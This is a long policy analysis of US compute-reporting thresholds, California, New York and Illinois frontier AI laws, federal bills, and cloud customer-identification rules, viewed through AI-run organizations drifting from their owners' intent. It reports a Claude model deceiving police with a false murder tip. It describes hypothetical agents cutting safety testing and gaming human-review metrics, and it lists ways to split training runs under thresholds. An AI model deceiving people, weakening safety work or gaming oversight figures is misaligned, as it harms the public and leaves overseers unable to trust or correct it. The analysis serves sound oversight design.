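2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, known as 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second.
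3. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
4. The biological threshold of 10^23 is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes.

The order did not specify the numerical precision at which to count operations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at a lower precision, so an owner of 50,000 H100s could have been above or below the cluster threshold depending on which figure it used.

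Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025, enough for 160 clusters of the reportable size. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

None of these requirements would have applied to the apartment company. If its agents had rented 1,000 H100s and trained models on them continuously for all eighteen months, they would have completed about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. In practice they would mostly have run models that someone else had trained, which did not count toward the threshold. The cluster report would not have covered them either, because a tenant does not possess the cluster. A business that size could have reached only the lower biological threshold, which a company training on DNA sequences with 1,000 chips would have passed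 in about three days.

The order therefore barely addressed AI-run organizations in general. From the reports it required, Commerce could have learned which developers were able to supply the models that manage such organizations, and something about how those models behaved in tests.

### Splitting a run

A developer that wants to train a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold, could divide the work in several ways.

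| Arrangement | Size of each part | Report under the order |
|---|---|---|
| One company uses two sites with 60,000 chips each | 6 × 10^19 operations per second at each site | Due for the training run, but not for either cluster |
| One company starts the training and a second continues it | 9 × 10^25 operations each | Depends on whether the law adds the two stages together |
| A company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation | The small model may need a tiny fraction of the computing | Due only for the large model |
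| A company adapts a finished model that it downloaded | Very little new computing | None is likely from the second company |

In the first arrangement, the two sites would finish the run together in about 43 days if the link between them did not slow the work. The company would still have to report the run, but nobody would have a record of the clusters to compare with its report.

The second arrangement is more troublesome. The order applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests counting all the computing that went into the model. But the second company may not know how much computing the first one used, and the first may never learn what the second did. If the companies are separate legal entities and their common owner is not on any register, Commerce would have trouble discovering the connection.

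Section 4.6 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risk that people would adapt openly published models or remove their safeguards, but it did not require anyone who did so to report.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the same methods of avoidance and notes that neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act came with an independent technical way to check the computing a company reports. It credits the order with showing that an agency can run a reporting scheme based on computing power, though nobody has tested such a scheme against companies determined to cheat.

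Some training runs could be split without such determination. An AI agent told to train a model cheaply might rent spare chips from five providers because each offered a discount that week. Every cluster report would be accurate, and each provider would see only an ordinary customer.

### Most new Claude models fall below the line

In 2023, 10^26 operations was a threshold for future models. Three years later, many of the most capable models are still below it because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

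Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the reporting threshold and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (message reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some presumably are, but size turned out to matter less than most outsiders expected.

backslashN (2026), who posts on the forum LessWrong, points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the new figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. So Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving that stage out of the count. backslashN calls the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters, because developers outside the monitored clusters may soon be able to build dangerous models.

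In a reply, Vladimir Nesov is less alarmed. He notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and guesses that its strongest public models, the Fable series, took more than 10^26 operations to train. He gives the example of a model that originally needed 3 × 10^26 operations. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a developer could match it with 10^26. That is exactly at the threshold, and the order covered only training runs above it. One further improvement would take the total below the threshold. These are an outsider's estimates, and his earlier guess about another Claude model was at least three times too high.

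A smaller developer could train a model without reporting either the model or its chips to Commerce. With 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the reportable cluster size, it could complete 3 × 10^25 operations in about 87 days at 40 percent utilization.

The finding is less of a problem for the rule as a way to identify companies. A developer with one model above the threshold, or one large enough computing cluster, would have had to start filing reports, and officials could then have asked it questions. Anthropic would very likely have had to file in 2026, but it would not have had to report most of the models it released that year, and Commerce would have had to ask to learn about them.

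### The case for counting operations

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the general argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical goods made by a handful of companies. A developer needs so many chips in one place that an inspector can find and count them. Governments can also withhold chips much more easily than ideas.

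*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes that regulators use training compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base decisions about those models on later tests. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. It costs little to calculate, and a threshold spares the great majority of companies any paperwork. Past research found that models tend to improve with more training compute, so the largest runs were a sensible place to look first.

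A filter can be useful even if it misses some cases, but Kaplan's figures show that someone has to keep adjusting it. Commerce planned to update its technical conditions as AI advanced. Heim and Koessler also discuss direct tests of what a model can do and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better training methods. Effective compute would have handled Nesov's example correctly, since his newer model, trained with less compute, would count as equal to the older one. But officials would need to know how efficient a company's methods are, which is among the company's most valuable secrets.

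In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss. It records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure generally means a more capable model. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He says, for example, that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems. Outside inspectors also cannot calculate loss by counting chips, so a regulator that used it would depend even more on companies' own reports.

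Some critics never accepted computing as a proxy for risk. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group. Any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and by 2026 missing dangerous models was plainly the more serious error. Thresholds also suit AI-run organizations poorly, because whether a company has drifted depends on what it does with a model. A regulator can learn very little about that from the computing used to train the model years earlier.

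### California's veto

While Commerce was drafting its rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put a similar threshold into state law. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo outside audits, report safety incidents and be able to shut their models down. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the definition would also have included a covered model fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million, and a state agency could have reset the computing threshold from 2027.

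Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model, so it would treat harmless and risky uses alike.

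The first objection is stronger now, given how much developers can do below 10^26. But it was a better argument for a lower or adjustable threshold than for having none, and the bill let the state adjust the number. The second is a fair objection to any rule based only on training. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, still thinks Governor Newsom should have signed it, and Newsom has since moved toward Wiener's position. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his administration recommended mandatory standards and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

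### The federal withdrawal

Commerce took comments on its proposed quarterly reporting rule until October 11, 2024. In mid-November, after Trump had won the election, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the ground that it hindered innovation. Trump repealed it within hours of his inauguration through Executive Order 14148, which also canceled many of Biden's other actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. This removed the order that the proposed rule was meant to implement, and Commerce never finished the rule.

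A second order that January made reducing regulatory burdens the policy for AI. Its supporters thought American companies could lose a contest with China if they had to stop to explain themselves to officials. The Biden administration had also appealed to competition, since Commerce wanted the reports partly to make sure good models were available to the defense industry. The two administrations disagreed about whether winning required the government to know what the companies were building.

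The new administration and its allies in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation, GovTech reported. Supporters argued that companies could not be expected to follow fifty different sets of rules. Experts advising California countered in a report that well-designed state laws could protect consumers and still leave room for federal action. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, one of several orders listed in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

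By June 2026 the White House again wanted some of the information that the repealed order had required. A new order invited developers to give the government access to their strongest models before release, but participation was voluntary and no license was required. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that several federal bills now go further.

### Why the duties were easy to withdraw

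The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. A presidential order had created it, which is the main reason another order could end it. When the Treasury exempted nearly every company from ownership reporting, twenty states could argue in court that Congress had limited the Treasury's power to grant exemptions. Nobody had a similar argument about training runs, because the Defense Production Act allowed a president to ask for reports but did not require him to. A finished rule would have helped a little, since it would have stayed in effect until Commerce repealed it separately.

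The failed moratorium supports this explanation. The administration canceled the federal reports in an afternoon, but it needed a vote of Congress to block state laws, and the vote went almost unanimously against it. A statute doesn't guarantee that a disclosure requirement will last, as the ownership register shows, but it makes the requirement harder to remove.

Secrecy probably made repeal easier too. Companies had good reasons to keep their plans and security measures confidential, but this meant that no journalist, researcher or state official had ever used the reports, and few people could say what the country would lose without them. If Commerce had published a yearly count of large training runs and the companies behind them, the public would have noticed when the figures stopped. A later president could require the reports again under the same Act, as long as Congress keeps it in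 force, but another president could cancel the requirement just as quickly.

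## State frontier AI laws and federal bills since 2025

After the federal government stopped requiring reports on training runs, three states passed laws imposing reporting duties on AI developers. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Dougherty (2026) describes as the first in the nation to require yearly independent audits. All three laws require large developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally.

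### What the three laws require

The laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Many capable models now fall below this threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as its intended uses. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report on internal use.

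| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general too |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
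| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

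The laws add the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by treating them as separate projects. A run split between two companies is harder to classify. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) define a developer partly by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so the second company could argue that the first company's share does not count.

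A safety framework explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover testing, security, release decisions and the possibility that a model will get around the developer's oversight.

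The developer chooses its own standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. But a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, and one that makes an important change to it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework works somewhat like the statement of purpose in Delaware's draft, because outsiders can compare it with what the company later does.

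The penalties are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. In California and Illinois, the fines for missing reports apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an executive who signs a summary prepared by AI agents would probably not be liable if it was reasonable to trust them.

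### Internal deployment

In all three laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to outsiders. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report about it, however much of the company's work the model does. The summaries of internal risk assessments provide some of the missing information.

The summaries are the part of these laws most relevant to drift. A report on internal use describes the company itself, including which work its models do and whether they could escape supervision, whereas a test of whether a model can help design a weapon describes a product. If models write most of a developer's code and evaluate the results of its experiments, the developer may be well on its way to becoming an AI-run organization.

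In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how a model with wide access inside an organization might "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with that organization's systems or decision-making", for example by altering the results of safety research. Executives who trusted those results could then approve a model they would have stopped if they had had accurate information.

A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but these provisions do not specify how many assessments it must make, and the assessments concern only catastrophic risk. Suppose that AI agents schedule experiments at a large developer and are instructed to meet release dates. Over a year, they cut the share of computing used for safety tests from 20 percent to 5 percent because tests delay releases. No human chose this, and the managers would object if they saw the figures. But no model has escaped control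 or caused an incident, so an assessment limited to those dangers could miss the change entirely.

### Employees, auditors and owners

California protects employees who report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the inquiry. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of these protections, but not that burden of proof. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law has none of these protections.

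The special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. The covered employees are well placed to notice drift in a developer's safety work, but there will be fewer of them if the developer gives that work to AI.

The Illinois audit depends less on someone coming forward. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to run them and given them real power. That last check could be very useful, because an auditor who asked which decisions the safety chief had reversed might learn that there were none in a year. The developer must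 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Illinois also revives some ownership reporting. A privately held large developer must list every person or entity that has held a beneficial stake of 5 percent or more in the past five years, and update the list when it changes. Because the list can include entities, it can name a holding company without naming that company's owners. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more, and often it will have none, though the SEC's 5 percent rule would apply to its shareholders. New York requires a similar statement from private developers, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

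### California's first year

The public cannot yet find out how many incident reports or internal-use summaries California has received, because both are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first report, with anonymized incident totals, and the attorney general's first count of employee reports are both due on January 1, 2027. Enforcement will be easier to follow, because the attorney general must sue to collect a penalty.

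In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's law as a way to gather evidence before legislators settle on stricter rules. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to check the claims. Much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues also say that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

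These laws do less to check disclosures than to require them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not itself give the office the power to inspect a developer or question its staff. An official who receives a reassuring summary of internal risks has little to compare it with, though Illinois's auditors should eventually provide a second account.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

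On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The model posed as a person who might have information about the case (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, and it does not seem to have diverted police resources (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026, citing other outlets). The company told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

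Probably none of the three laws would have required a report. Only California's was in force. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one very likely took less than 10^26 operations to train, in which case California merely encourages a report. Even for a larger model, the tip would have had to fit the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three states:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
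- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived the police rather than Anthropic.

To see how the deadlines work, suppose instead that a model above the threshold had sent the tip, that officers had injured an innocent man while acting on it, and that a regulator accepted this as a loss of control. Suppose also that Anthropic learned all this on September 21.

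| Law | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | October 6 |
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | September 24 |
| Illinois | Learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | September 24 |
| All three, if someone is still in imminent danger | Discovering the danger | September 22, to the police or another suitable authority |

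California would have received its report a day before the police heard from Anthropic. But all of these deadlines run only from when the developer finds out, so the 65 days between the tip and its assumed discovery would not have broken any of them. A developer that seldom reads its logs therefore has more time to report than a careful one.

It is also unclear when the reporting period starts if an AI monitor flags an incident and no human opens the alert, because the developer may not have discovered the incident. Delaware's draft would settle this by presuming that a company knows what its agent knows, but California's law has no such presumption.

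The tip is a small example of what regulators would want to hear about early. A model went beyond anything its developer wanted, lied to a public body, and was not noticed for months. None of this has to be reported until someone is hurt or a catastrophe becomes more likely.

### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed wider incident reporting. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would decide which models to cover and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In the invented version of the Philadelphia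 case, the report would have been due on September 28. Commerce would still have to write the thresholds that determine whether the real tip would have counted.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements, which include model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The duties would grow with the developer's size, and coverage would depend on its spending on AI research and development. Using spending is a sensible change from counting only the computing operations used in training, since a developer cannot hide its spending by training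 more efficiently.

Neither bill has become law. Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft on June 4. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes that draft as an attempt to write the three states' approach into federal law.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has published a blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover developers that have passed 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the state laws, it would count internal use as deployment. The blueprint's most original part is a set of confidential filings on how far AI has taken over a developer's research.

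ARI borrows the timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. Each developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in the automation of its research. The filings would contain:

- the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, in each of four categories of research activity
- the developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI work replaces, but only as a supplement
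- the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined
- the state of human review, measured against a fixed test of meaningful oversight
- in a notice of material change, measures of the gain in automation and any precautions it triggered under the company's framework

The test of oversight has four main conditions. Humans must be able to step in, and must do so, before the AI's work becomes part of larger projects. The volume and speed of the work must still let a supervisor assess each action. Supervisors must have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe. The review procedure must leave humans in material control of autonomous decisions.

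These figures could reveal a fall in the share of work that people review, as an invented example shows. In one quarter, a developer's AI agents produce 200,000 pieces of work and its staff examine 20,000 of them, or 10 percent. In the next quarter, the agents produce a million pieces and the staff examine 25,000. The staff have examined more work, but the rate has fallen to 2.5 percent. If there are ten reviewers, each examines about 40 pieces a day and can spend 12 minutes on each. An official could ask whether that is long enough, and who decided that the rest needed no review.

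Kulveit and colleagues wanted someone to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. ARI's filings would come closer to that than any other disclosure in the state laws or federal bills, though they would cover only research at a few companies. Officials would also receive them while humans still do enough of the work to explain it. ARI argues that oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the time to set up reporting is limited.

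A developer could still improve its numbers without improving its oversight. It could divide harmless work into thousands of tiny outputs and have staff approve them in bulk, which would raise the sampling rate. It could also add a human who clicks "approve" and stop calling the work autonomous. AI agents that prepare the filing might find these methods on their own if they were instructed to keep the figures looking good. ARI prefers measures that an examiner can audit, and would require developers to keep the underlying records. This would work only if a regulator inspected those records fairly often.

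ARI's plan would penalize knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure by itself, which would give a developer a reason to admit that its review rate has fallen sharply. Congress has not adopted the plan. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

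### Burden and preemption

Engine, a group that represents startups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them. This is plausible, because a developer can pass on its costs or delay a model. But the direct costs fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the leading ones published safety frameworks before any law required it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states passed modest laws that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones.

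The objection that states will create fifty different sets of rules is also weaker than it was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. All three also let state agencies accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones. Illinois is stricter because, according to Wilson Sonsini, a federal rule must also match the state's requirements for audits and risk assessments.

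The White House still wants states to stop regulating AI. Its December 2025 order threatened to withhold federal funding from them, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the three frontier laws. Fortune (2026) reported that when Illinois's bill reached the governor's desk in June, its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed President Trump's threat.

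A single federal law would cover developers everywhere and could fund better examiners. But if Congress replaced the state laws and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal one, as the Treasury did with ownership reporting, reporting would end. ARI's version avoids this by letting developers meet a state duty by complying with federal law only where the federal duty is at least as protective, and states could still require more. The state laws would also be a useful fallback because ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

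### Firms that buy their AI

All of these duties fall on companies that build frontier models. The apartment company only pays for access to one, and if its agents turn the company into a trading firm, that change doesn't require anyone to file a framework, an incident report or a summary of internal use. The same is true of Andon Labs if it runs Luna on another company's model.

The developer would have to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them when it released the model, but these laws don't require it to report what each customer does with the model, which it may not know. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. A tenant could write to the office about the neglected buildings, but it would have no reason to act because a broken boiler doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

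## Identifying the customers of cloud computing providers

The apartment company builds no models, but its agents have to run on someone's computers. If they rent chips to improve their trading, the cloud provider that bills them knows how much computing they use. A customer identification rule, also called a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, would require that provider to establish who its customer is, as a bank must. The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but never finished it. In November 2026 it adopted a narrower rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips.

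### The January 2024 proposal

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, combines concerns from two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then move to new ones before investigators can trace them. President Biden's 2023 AI order added a concern about foreigners who rent American chips to train AI models.

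The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choice. A business that only pays for access to a finished AI model would probably not count as a customer. Providers would have had to:

- collect every customer's name, address, email, phone number and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which anyone uses the account
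- identify the customer's beneficial owners, under the same two tests as the Corporate Transparency Act
- verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a reasonable belief about who they are
- put any new beneficial owner through the same identification procedure
- make their foreign resellers, which buy computing and sell it on, run similar checks
- report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks

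Providers could choose how to verify customers. If they could not verify a customer's identity, they could refuse the account or monitor it more closely while they tried again. They did not have to verify Americans, so a US apartment company with an American owner would have given its details and nobody would have checked them.

The rule treated American resellers as providers. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), a provider could not supply a foreign reseller without making all reasonable efforts to ensure that the reseller complied. Providers would have had to file a report on AI training, naming the customer and disclosing the training run, once they had "knowledge" of the transaction. A provider that deliberately avoided finding out would have counted as knowing. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model for later.

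### From identity checks to chip licenses

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had repealed Biden's order, the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could have gone ahead with them alone. Instead, attention moved to China's use of rented chips. The think tank IAPS estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the computing power China reportedly rents could increase its supply by at least 60 percent in 2026.

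On January 12, 2026, the House passed a bill 369 to 22 that would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled technology (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill. Gottheimer's office says it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*), but Moolenaar says it will require providers to verify their users (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, 2026).

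Gottheimer's office explains that the law now generally forbids cloud providers from giving customers' content or records to the government. This is a serious obstacle to using them as a source of third-party reports. A provider that noticed the apartment company turning into a trading firm could not simply tell a regulator. The bill would not change that, because it concerns customers associated with US adversaries.

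Commerce then acted without waiting for the Senate. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that position by regulating the chips. Per Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

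Computing counts as significant above a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. Biden's order set its threshold for reporting a cluster at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

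According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), data centers and chip exporters must check whether anyone in those countries owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. This is the closest rule the United States has in force to a customer identification duty for computing, but it concerns where a customer's parent company is headquartered. If the apartment company rented 1,000 H100s, a data center could stop asking questions once it established that the company was American.

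### Egan and Heim's fuller scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published a few months before Commerce's proposal, puts forward a scheme based more on a customer's size than its nationality. The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing reached roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would have qualified. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Egan and Heim also consider extending the scheme to technology companies that use their own chips.

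A provider would collect proof of the customer's company registration and a list of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, and check them against official registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

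After that, the provider would watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It can do some of this without reading any of the customer's data:

- It knows how many hours each type of chip ran, because it bills for them.
- It knows how the chips connect to each other, because the customer orders the arrangement. Training a model tends to need a different arrangement from running a finished one.
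- It might learn more from patterns of network traffic, which Egan and Heim suggest as a subject for research.

These signs are indirect. Training and running models both take a lot of computing, and Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is doing.

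The provider would keep its records and report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing than the leading models need. The apartment company meets none of these criteria. The provider would reassess the company if its use of chips changed greatly, but would probably keep the result in its own files.

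Even so, the reassessment could be valuable. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, and the apartment company's agents run 1,000 H100s continuously at 40 percent utilization.

1. The chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second.
2. They reach 50 percent of the threshold, or 10^25 operations, after about 289 days.
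3. They reach 80 percent after about 463 days.
4. They cross the threshold after about 579 days, or 19 months.

If the company rented 1,000 chips, the first warning would come more than eight months before it finished its eighteen-month change into a trading firm. The owner might first learn of the trading when an employee of the provider called her to ask why a landlord needed so many chips. But few companies of that size would rent 1,000 chips, and with 50 the first warning would take almost 16 years.

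### A human opens the account and an agent runs it

Egan and Heim mention AI agents as customers only in a footnote. They imagine a model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, and they want checks to ensure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. These checks would stop an agent with no company behind it, but an agent working for the apartment company would pass, as would one of Delaware's proposed AI companies.

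Suppose the apartment company's owner opens a cloud account herself to store leases, then gives her agents the password. Suppose also that the provider carries out every check in both schemes, including on Americans.

| Step | What the provider learns | Would it reveal the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | The owner's contact details and her stated purpose, storing leases | No, because she filled in the form |
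| Identity document | She exists, and she owns the company | No, because the document is genuine |
| Payment | The company pays, and its bills rise sharply | Not directly, but the rise is a reason to call her |
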